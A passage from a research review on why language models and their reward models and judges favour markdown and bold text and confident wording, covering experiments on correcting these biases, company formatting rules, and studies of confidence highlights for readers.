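| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| People | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown considerably more often than people did. The human figure is weak, however. It comes from two people, one of them Soumik. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed with each other on only about half of the pairs. Soumik excluded the responses of a third person, who picked the first answer all 30 times. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the true figure could be between 44% and 70%, and two people can't represent readers in general. Even 70% would be well below the rates for both Gemini models and Claude.

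The judges' preference depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing their scores were +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, at −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may be more useful in technical answers, in which case part of the preference would be reasonable. The test also changed several kinds of formatting at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of bold. All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

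A judge that chooses a worse answer because of its markdown does more harm than one that uses markdown only to break ties. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for the more harmful bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then had a language model remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They kept the 304 pairs in which a second model judged that the better answer was still better, and counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

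Formatting changed a substantial minority of correct choices even for strong judges. The rate ranged from 12.2% for Kimi-K2 to 61.9% for Auto-J, an older model trained specifically to judge. It was 13.7% for o4-mini and 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among seven reward models, it ranged from 20.4% to 50.2%. Two newer models from the Skywork series had rates of 20.4% and 22.2%, compared with 46.8% for an older one.

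Some of these changes may have had other causes. The researchers' example of a formatted answer adds not only bold but also the words "Analysis Summary" and "After careful calculation", which could sway a judge on their own. Judges' choices also change for no clear reason. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude switched from a correct choice to a wrong one 384 times and from a wrong choice to a correct one 291 times.

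### Do reward models favour formatting more than people do?

The best evidence that reward models may not share people's preferences comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to include lists, then rewrite them again without the lists, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. They made similar pairs for length, technical jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models.

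The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, in roughly 15% of pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often. By this measure, the models had learned people's taste for lists quite accurately, and their main failure was rewarding answers that sounded expert or covered many points without saying anything specific.

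This is hard to reconcile with Soumik's finding that people barely preferred markdown. Bharadwaj and colleagues' human figure is more reliable because they had far more participants, about 300 for the test of lists, and took the majority of three votes on each pair. But they tested lists in answers to short questions, while Soumik tested full markdown across several kinds of task. Their participants also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have favored lists because "it has a clear list" is an easy reason to give. People may well like a list in a short factual answer but not headings and bold in a story.

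Neither experiment compared people with reward models on bold alone. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs would suit this comparison, but they showed the pairs only to models. They also examined existing votes and concluded that people preferred bold and lists too, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. However, the answers compared in those votes also differed in content.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a different kind of test, built from 140,000 Arena votes. It selects cases in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, yet the voter chose the shorter one. If a reward model chooses the longer answer in one of these cases, its choice differs from the human voter's. However, the test can't separate formatting from length. It also includes only cases in which people went against the usual pattern, so even a reward model that matched people's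 average preferences would look biased.

Better reward models should lead to less formatting if current ones exaggerate people's preference for it. But even with a reward model that reproduces this preference accurately, the chat model may still format too much, because training can turn a preference that holds on average into a rule for every answer.

### Does the same training reward confident wording?

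Preference training also seems to discourage models from expressing doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward answers that sound knowledgeable and penalise those that admit uncertainty, so models learn to produce what looks like knowledge. It offers no measurements, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

Fein and colleagues had five reward models score answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When an answer was wrong, the version that admitted doubt should have scored higher, but all five models scored the direct version higher. When only the right answer contained the phrase, the models more often scored the wrong answer above it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

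A confidence score can have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to the ends of answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also asked two chat models, and their versions from before preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a wide range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

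Preference training penalises doubt more than it rewards emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that stressed certainty 0.82, and statements that expressed doubt −1.86. Human annotators also slightly preferred plain text to text that stressed its certainty. Chat models after preference training used more words of certainty than of doubt, while models without it did the opposite. This is roughly what one would expect if reward models penalise both, but doubt much more.

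People's judgments may be partly responsible. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with ratings of overall quality (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which had extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this comparison preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

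Raters seem less swayed by how confident an answer sounds when they know the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave people a reference answer and had them mark 100 responses, some of which expressed doubt or certainty. The wording had no noticeable effect on their marks, although it did bias LLM judges. People who supply preference data often have no reference answer, so they are more like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

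### Are the two habits linked?

Preference training can encourage both formatting and confident wording, but nobody appears to have shown that one depends on the other. The two preferences can occur in the same reward model. ArmoRM chose bold in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs and was also one of the models that favoured high confidence scores in Leng and colleagues' experiment.

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough check of whether formatting bias and a bias toward assertive wording are linked, because it measures both in the same 18 judges and reward models. Those that formatting misled more often were also more likely to be misled by assertive wording, with a correlation of about 0.81 in the published figures. However, susceptibility to formatting correlates almost as strongly (0.80) with a preference for answers full of specific details and numbers. The most likely explanation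 is that weaker judges are easier to mislead in general.

There is also some evidence against a close link. If reward models treated bold as a sign of certainty, they might also reward words of certainty, but the reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored such words below plain statements. ArmoRM strongly prefers bold, yet it chose answers with an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here are" only 28.5% of the time. An eager opening is not quite the same as confidence in the facts, however. These results come from different models and tests, so they make a shared cause less likely but don't rule it out.

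Researchers could test directly whether rewarding bold text changes how often a chat model hedges. They would train two copies of the model, one with a reward model that scores bold text higher and one with a reward model whose scores don't depend on bold, and compare how often each copy hedges. Zhang and colleagues ran much of this experiment but reported only how often the trained models used bold and lists, not how often they hedged.

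Even a strong link would not mean that models bold the claims they are most sure of. None of these experiments moved the bold from a true claim to a false one in the same answer, so it is unknown whether this would lower a reward model's score.

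## Can developers restrain the habit, and what happens when they do?

Developers can restrain formatting by correcting the reward model, by changing how an LLM judge compares answers, or by instructing the finished chatbot. In published tests, corrections to reward models have worked best, and changes to judges' prompts have helped only a little. Instructions are the easiest to change, but no published tests seem to cover the ones that the large companies use. These remedies change how much formatting appears, but they don't make the claims that remain in bold any more likely to be true.

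### Deleting formatted examples

If a reward model learns a preference for bold from its training data, developers can try deleting the answers that contain bold. Zhang and colleagues tried this twice, with mixed results. As described earlier, the first reward model still slightly preferred bold, and training a chat model against it still increased the chat model's use of bold and lists. The second was close to evenly split, choosing bold in 49.0% of matched pairs and lists in 52.5%.

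The bigger problem was the loss of data. Lists are so common in chatbot answers that deleting every pair with formatting removed 57% of the training data. The resulting reward model did clearly worse on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers.

The chat model used more lists even though the first reward model chose them only 51% of the time. This may be because answers with lists also tend to be longer or to cover more points. A reward model that scores those qualities highly would increase the use of lists even if it gave no extra credit for the lists themselves. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, a reward model can look neutral on matched pairs and still encourage formatting.

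### Scoring formatting separately

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping all the data and training the reward model to give each answer two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer won. The training also minimises a penalty:

|correlation(quality score, amount of formatting)| − correlation(format score, amount of formatting)

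The amount of formatting is a simple count of bold words or list items. The first term is smallest when the quality score is unrelated to that count, and subtracting the second rewards the format score for following it closely. The format score therefore absorbs the preference for formatting. After training, the developer discards it and uses only the quality score. (The paper names the format score as the one used for testing, but this is apparently a slip, since that score would mostly reward formatting.)

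The method came from earlier work on length. Bold was harder to handle because every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers in the data contained bold. Many batches of training examples had none, which made the correlation meaningless. Zhang and colleagues solved this by sorting the pairs by whether they contained the formatting and skipping the penalty for batches without it.

The table shows the main results. The last column is the plain average of RewardBench's four categories, after the researchers removed pairs where formatting might have influenced the official answer.

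| Training method | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two scores for bold, unsorted | 56.0% | – | 76.1% |
| Two scores for bold, sorted | 54.5% | – | 85.6% |
| Two scores for bold and lists, sorted | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

With the sorting step, the correction almost eliminated the reward model's preference for bold and lists and left the model about as accurate as before. Skipping that step made the correction do even more damage than deleting the data.

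Any overcorrection by this method was small. If formatted answers are better on average, a quality score can be uncorrelated with formatting only if it marks formatted answers down. But plain versions did not win most matched pairs, as they would have if that penalty were large.

Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to rank existing chatbots, not to train one. All four Llama-based models fell by one to three places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. A chatbot trained with the corrected scores would probably use less bold text, but the earlier experiment with deleted data is a reason to test that.

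### Putting lists on the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples instead. They started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include the feature, then paired the new version with the original winner. This gave the reward model many examples in which the answer with the feature was the worse one. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

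The measure of success was how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges. Across five features, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vague answers, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and from jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

For lists, the method made things slightly worse, with disagreement rising from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had rated lists about as favorably as people did, so there was little to correct, and the new examples made them rate lists less favorably than people did. The comparison used only 100 questions, so the increase could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect from training a model to associate lists with bad answers.

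Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward model that gives formatting no weight, while Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted one that gives it as much weight as people do. Ignoring formatting loses something of value if people like lists because lists are useful, but matching people's preferences keeps the problem if they like lists partly because a tidy answer seems more trustworthy. Neither team measured what readers believed, so their results can't show which aim is better.

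Correcting one bias can make another worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of the reward model FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. Compared with the original, it scored answers with bold text higher less often (a win rate of 77.5% against 95.5%) but scored answers with lists higher more often (84% against 68.5%). Developers therefore have to test for each kind of formatting separately.

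### Prompts for judges

An LLM judge is easier to adjust than a reward model, because the developer can change its prompt. Soumik compared several ways of doing this on the five judges described earlier, using the same style bias score, in which 0 means no preference between markdown and prose.

Asking the judge to analyse the answers step by step before choosing helped most. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49, but both judges still preferred markdown by a wide margin.

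Another common technique is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and call a tie if the verdicts differ. This changed style bias by no more than 0.06, which isn't surprising, because the technique is meant to detect bias towards whichever answer comes first. A judge biased towards markdown will choose it in both positions.

Soumik also combined the two techniques with a rubric that made the judge rate accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The style bias score barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74), fell slightly for Llama (from 0.40 to 0.35) and rose for Claude (to 0.73). Yet on a separate set of 400 comparisons, the same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human choices from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who checked only overall agreement would have thought the judge had improved a lot and missed that its bias toward markdown had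 not fallen.

The step-by-step prompt may also have the side effect of biasing GPT-4o towards padded answers. GPT-4o's score on a similar scale rose from −0.04, almost no preference between short and padded answers, to +0.26 with the prompt, though these scores come from only 50 pairs.

Soumik recommends either removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers or telling the judge to ignore it, but did not test either option. Removing bold should work almost by definition, because the judge can't favor formatting it never sees. Tables would be harder to remove without damaging the answer. If the judge's choices were then used to train a chat model, they would not push it to use either more or less bold than it already does.

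### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Companies can also tell the finished chatbot how to format its answers, as Anthropic does in Claude's system prompt. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the company publishes the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, including old versions. Anthropic leaves out some blocks of instructions for particular tools and features.

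In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Breunig set the formatting rules for two versions of Claude side by side. (Breunig linked to a copy on GitHub. A passage on overused words such as "honestly" is the same there as in Willison's post, which used Anthropic's own pages.)

In the older prompt, for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told the model to avoid over-formatting with bold, headings, lists and bullet points, and to use lists only on request or where they were "essential for clarity". In a later paragraph, it told Claude to write reports, technical documentation and explanations in prose, with no bullets, numbered lists or excessive bold unless the person asked for a list. These two rules don't fit together well, since someone asking how to reset a router might get numbered steps under the first and a paragraph under the second.

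The Fable 5.1 prompt, published by early September 2026, is looser. Lists now only have to "help with clarity", and Anthropic removed both the paragraph requiring prose in reports and explanations and the general warning against bold. Claude should still use the minimum formatting needed for clarity. Anthropic added that Claude should always comply when someone asks for little or no formatting. It also told Claude to use no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional conversations, because formatting "lends a more formal and professional tone".

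Breunig argues that the old rules had a bad effect on style. Fable 5 and Opus 5, in Breunig's words, "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig puts this down partly to a prompt that discouraged bullets without saying why. (That is a little unfair, since the old prompt did mention clarity and a natural tone.)

This is one reader's impression, and the prompt may not be the main cause. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with very little markdown in Freeburg's tests, which used no system prompt, so some of the restraint probably comes from training. Anthropic or an outside researcher could check by giving Fable 5 the same questions with and without the prompt's formatting paragraphs and asking people to compare the prose.

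If Breunig is right, though, the instruction removed the bullet marks but not the habit of composing in bullet points. That may be the worst combination for a reader, because the text is as clipped as a list but harder to skim, and its short, flat statements leave little room for words like "usually" or "about".

Willison quotes another instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. This instruction may matter more for how sure Claude's answers sound. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had introduced similar wording with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A short caveat may be easier to take in than a long one, but it is also easier to miss, especially if the main answer has bold text and the caveat doesn't.

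### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, under the guideline "Be clear and direct", OpenAI stated that bold, italics and bulleted lists should be "used judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". Another guideline made markdown the default for all output. Models could follow both guidelines, because a plain paragraph is also valid markdown, but OpenAI was offering them a full set of formatting tools with only a general warning about using them.

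Both were guidelines, the Spec's lowest level of authority, so a model could depart from them when the context suggested it should. In *sharing the latest model spec*, OpenAI gave "clarity and usability" as its goal for the style section.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

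OpenAI had hinted at this change in March, when *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) noted that some rules existed to make up for less capable models. Its example was a rule advising models to show their working on hard problems before answering, which newer models do without being told. That rule was in "Be clear and direct", the guideline that also covered bold.

A model can learn to show its working because doing so leads to more right answers, which training rewards. Formatting may be different, because the experiments with reward models show that training can also reward bold that adds nothing. If a company removes a written rule on formatting and relies on the model's judgment, that judgment will partly reflect what the model learned in preference training, unless the company has also corrected the reward model.

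### Do the companies mention confidence or accuracy?

OpenAI's 2025 guideline bases its formatting rules on ease of scanning, and the two Claude prompts base theirs on clarity and tone. Neither company gives confidence or accuracy as a reason for these rules.

| Rules | What they ask for | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Judicious use of bold, italics and bullets | Helps people scan the answer |
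| Claude Fable 5 prompt | As little formatting as possible, and mostly prose | Clarity and a natural tone |
| Claude Fable 5.1 prompt | Lists where they help, and no formatting in personal chats | Clarity, and formatting sounds formal |

OpenAI deals with uncertainty separately, through wording. In the 2025 Spec, it asks the model to be open about where it is speculating and to avoid excessive hedging. The 2026 version includes a value of honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model following this value arguably shouldn't put a guess in bold, but that is an inference from a general principle.

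Anthropic's point about tone comes closest to the concern that readers trust formatted text too much. If formatting makes a chat sound professional, it may also make a claim sound more authoritative. Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion in the prompt. It treats the professional tone as a problem only when someone wants a friendly conversation, so its point usually wouldn't apply to a question about a drug dose or a tax deadline.

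### Less bold does not mean better bold

If a developer cuts the amount of bold, readers get fewer misleading signals, but the bold that remains may be just as misleading as before. In the invented audit described earlier, for example, removing the bold from a random half of the 600 bold claims would leave 300 that are, on average, as misleading as the original set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
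| Bold claims | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong claims in bold | 102 | 51 |
| Share of bold claims that are correct | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Share of plain claims that are correct | 91.1% | 89.7% |

Half as many wrong claims now appear in bold, which helps readers who trust bold text. But any one bold claim still has a 17% chance of being wrong. The accuracy gap between bold and plain text has narrowed from 8.1 points to 6.7 only because less accurate claims that used to be bold are now plain. To raise the accuracy of bold claims above 83.0%, the developer would have to choose which claims stay bold by how likely they are to be right.

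None of the remedies described here takes into account whether the formatted text is true. Zhang and colleagues' penalty depends on the number of bold words, so a false date in bold is penalized as much as a true one. Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples concern whether an answer has a list, and the companies' rules concern when formatting is appropriate.

Using less bold might even make each bold phrase more persuasive. A reader who sees a dozen bold phrases in every answer may learn to ignore them, while a single bold phrase in a page of plain text stands out. In the example, if halving the number of bold claims doubled the extra trust readers gave each one, total misplaced trust would stay about the same. No one seems to have measured how readers' trust changes with the amount of bold, though a study could easily do so by varying the number of bold phrases in otherwise identical answers.

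Removing bold altogether would avoid this problem. Readers would then judge the answer by other cues, such as its length and how sure the wording sounds, and those can mislead them too.

### What readers lose

Formatting also helps people, and any general restraint takes some of that help away. Someone resetting a router has to look away from the screen after each step and then find their place again, which is much easier in a numbered list than in a paragraph. Under the Fable 5 rules, the surest way to get a numbered list was to ask for one, so the restraint mainly disadvantages people who don't know they can ask.

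Bharadwaj and colleagues found a small loss of this kind with lists. Their participants mostly preferred short answers with lists, and the corrected reward models matched that preference less often. The loss probably depends on the subject, since Soumik's judges liked markdown much more in technical answers than in creative writing. A rule that allows formatting in technical answers and discourages it in stories and personal chats, roughly as the Fable 5.1 prompt does, should therefore keep much of the benefit.

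Developers could also treat bold and lists differently. A numbered list shows the order in which to do things, which is useful whether or not the reader sees the list as a sign of reliability. Bold singles out particular words, so it is more likely to make one claim look more certain than another. Zhang and colleagues' method can correct for either kind of formatting alone, which would let a developer reduce a reward model's bias toward bold without changing its bias toward lists.

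Readers would miss bold more in long answers than in short ones. In a three-sentence reply about a library's opening hours, anyone can find the closing time without bold. In two pages about a new medicine, a person may be looking for the one warning not to take it with alcohol, and bolding that warning could help readers more than removing all the misleading bold would.

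## Could formatting be made to show how sure the model is?

Researchers have tested several kinds of factuality indicators, which are coloured highlights and labels designed to show how reliable an answer is. In some experiments they helped people catch errors, and in others they only raised trust or changed very little. Training a model to bold only what it is sure of looks harder, because bold would no longer show readers what matters most and models are often sure of things that are false.

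### Red and green numbers

The clearest success comes from an experiment in which Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs with the help of an AI search tool. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw a measurement in red if the model, GPT-3, had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the same red numbers and all other measurements in green.

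Everyone made three choices, and on the last one the model's first answer often contained a wrong figure. On that choice, 26% of the people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The three groups did about equally well on the two easier choices.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the coloured groups, 24 people began the second choice with a single question comparing both cars, and they asked 5 useful follow-up questions. On the third choice, 31 people began this way and asked 15. In the plain group, 19 people began this way and only 2 followed up. People who saw the colours caught more errors but didn't trust the tool noticeably more or less. Average reliability ratings were between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 in all three groups, and the differences could be chance.

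However, Spatharioti and colleagues made the marks more reliable than an ordinary chatbot's would be. They gave GPT-3 the true measurements in advance for everything except the first query on the last choice, so the model was usually right when it was confident, and a second question brought up the correct figure. The experiment therefore shows how people use reliable marks.

Adding green to the red made little difference. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 53% could easily be due to chance. This is discouraging for using bold to show confidence, because bold would serve the same purpose as the green.

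### Higher trust is not better checking

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer with several errors, and a source text to check it against. They rated the plain answer first, then six versions with scores for how well each phrase or term matched the source. They most liked the version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green.

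That version raised average trust in the AI system from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. The wording, including the errors, stayed the same. It can be sensible to trust a system more when it flags its own mistakes, but participants never had to find a mistake, so we can't tell from these experiments whether they got better at finding them.

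Colouring every phrase raised participants' ratings of how easy the answer was to check from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment. The rating also rose in the second experiment, from 4.81 to 5.03, but that rise could be chance. Putting a number on every term made checking feel much harder in the second experiment, with a rating of 3.57. Everyone saw the plain version first, so some of these changes may come from having already read the answer and the source once.

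Do and colleagues suggest that the scores brought trust closer to what the answer deserved. People who had thought the plain answer was accurate came to trust the system less, while people who had noticed the answer's faults came to trust the system more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the plain answer was accurate. Unusually high or low ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate something again, whatever they see in between.

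*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) measured both trust and judgment. The researchers split 148 IBM employees into five groups and gave them ChatGPT biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. The marks in the text were based on human annotators' labels for every fact, so they were far more accurate than a chatbot's own would be. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

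| What readers saw | Correct judgments | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong parts in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Right parts in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Wrong parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Wrong parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

The blue highlights are the closest thing to a test of bold as a sign of confidence, and participants did no better with them than with plain text. A reader who accepted the blue facts and rejected the rest would have been right nearly every time, so many participants evidently didn't use the colour that way.

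Orange highlights had the lowest score, although the difference from plain text was not statistically reliable. Readers may have relied on the colour instead of checking. They opened Wikipedia for 37% of the biographies with orange highlights, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Removing the wrong parts or making them vague raised trust, and led to more correct judgments than marking them in orange did. This was partly because the false statements were no longer in the answer. A participant who rejected any statement missing from the answer would have done well without checking anything.

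A real chatbot would also have to guess which parts to remove, and would remove many true ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a fairly typical confidence signal. To cut its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### When the mark is wrong

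Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested what happens when an indicator is misleading. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw one of four indicators that gave a level of confidence: a small label, a larger bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence shown with source icons. The level could be high or low whether the answer was right or wrong. Other participants saw source icons alone or no indicator.

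People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it had a high-confidence mark and 3.62 when it had a low-confidence mark. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The mark therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and there was no sign that people resisted the mark better when it was wrong.

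The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average, against 0.41), perhaps partly because it had started higher. Warren and colleagues conclude that false high confidence reduces trust more than false low confidence, and that designers should therefore err on the side of caution. The comparison is a little unfair, because a low-confidence mark is misleading only when the answer is right, and people generally trusted the chatbot more after learning that it had been right. The advice still makes sense, since following a wrong dose is usually worse than double-checking a right one.

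### Which words to mark

Bold usually falls on a few words, so it matters whether marks on single words help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, another saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

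Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The extra agreement may have come from the words with little red, which could have looked safe by comparison. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model can split the probability between "usually" and "typically", where either would fit, and then give a high probability to a wrong dose. Spatharioti and colleagues avoided most of this problem by colouring only the measurements that decided which car was better.

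Highlights that explain a verdict are less useful still, at least in one study of tutoring. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave a verdict that was right 80% of the time. In some rounds it also highlighted the words it considered good praise, which indicated its reasons but not its confidence. The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed a wrong verdict. They did make the task much slower, with the average time per item rising from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds for tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 for the others. (The highlights in *HoT*, by contrast, saved time.)

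Words may be a better way to express doubt, because readers don't need a key to understand them. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of the participants help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. When some of the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

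Being able to act on a mark also seems to help readers. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence marks with a system that explained each doubtful passage and suggested what to do about it. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the explanations and suggestions. The study was small, but its result fits the car experiment, in which people who saw a red number could ask again.

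### A rule for bolding only what is sure

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot to bold only the claims it is sure of. The rule below is an illustration, not an established method. A bold claim earns 1 point if it is right and loses *k* points if it is wrong. A plain claim earns nothing. If a claim has probability *p* of being right, the average reward for bolding it is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

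This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, bolding is worthwhile for any claim that is more likely right than wrong. With *k* = 9, the probability must be above 90%, and with *k* = 99, above 99%. The developer chooses *k* by deciding how much worse it is to put a false claim in bold than to leave a true one plain.

Here is the rule with *k* = 9, applied to the invented library answer from the beginning. The rewards are expected values, calculated from the model's own confidence.

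| Claim | Model's confidence | Expected reward for bold | Bold? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open until 8 pm on Thursdays | 60% | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 | No | No |
| Return box by the side door | 95% | 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| In this building since 1911 | 97% | 0.97 − 0.27 = +0.70 | Yes | No |

The rule removes the bold from the wrong closing time, as the developer wanted. But it also bolds the building's age, which is false and which the user didn't ask about. The user now has to look for the closing time in the plain text.

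### How the rule fails

The rule rewards trivial truths. "Libraries lend books" is almost certain to be right, so bolding it earns nearly a full point, and a model trained this way could raise its score by adding sentences like it. The developer could multiply both the reward and the penalty by how much the claim matters to the question, so that trivia would earn nothing. But this wouldn't change the 90% threshold, so the closing time would still be in plain text.

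A model could also score higher by being vague. It might replace "until 8 pm" with "into the evening", which is true whether the library closes at 6 or 8. Do and Geyer made doubtful claims vague on purpose, and their readers did well. But someone who plans to arrive at 7 needs to know the closing time.

The rule also depends on the model being able to distinguish its right claims from its wrong ones. Suppose a model can't do this, but 98% of its claims are right. Bolding every claim earns 0.98 − 9 × 0.02, or 0.80 points per claim, so the model bolds everything. If only 85% are right, bolding loses half a point per claim, so the model bolds nothing. Either way, the formatting doesn't help readers decide which claims to trust. Raising *k* as models improve doesn't solve this, because a model that can't sort its claims will only switch from bolding everything to bolding nothing.

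Training would also need a fact-checker to award the points. If it wrongly rejected a tenth of true claims, even a claim certain to be true would score 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 on average. That error rate is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues' automatic checker disagreed with people on about 11% of facts, though not necessarily by rejecting true ones.

### The nearest published training

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a model to bold text according to its confidence. The closest precedent is in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which used about 50 examples in a prompt to teach a model when to add a phrase such as "I'm sure". The examples included the phrase only if the model had given the correct answer a probability above 50%, which is the same threshold as the bolding rule with *k* = 1. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting calibration as poor, especially for phrases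 that suggested high certainty.

More recent training uses scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model rated each sentence's accuracy, and the main part of the reward depended on

*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)

where *f* is the sentence's accuracy and *c* is the stated confidence, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A false sentence scores −0.92 if the model states 60% confidence and −2.30 if it states 90%. A true sentence at 90% scores −0.11. The model therefore does best on average by stating its real chance of being right, and it pays heavily for confident errors.

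Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, became better calibrated with this training. Scoring was also about 20 times faster than with methods that generate several answers and compare them.

*LoVeC* doesn't involve bold, but a chat interface could use its scores to decide what to bold. For example, the interface could bold every sentence with a score of 9 or more, and the developer could change that threshold without retraining the model. This would be more flexible than training the model to bold text itself. However, a sentence that contains both a closing time and the location of a return box would get only one score for both.

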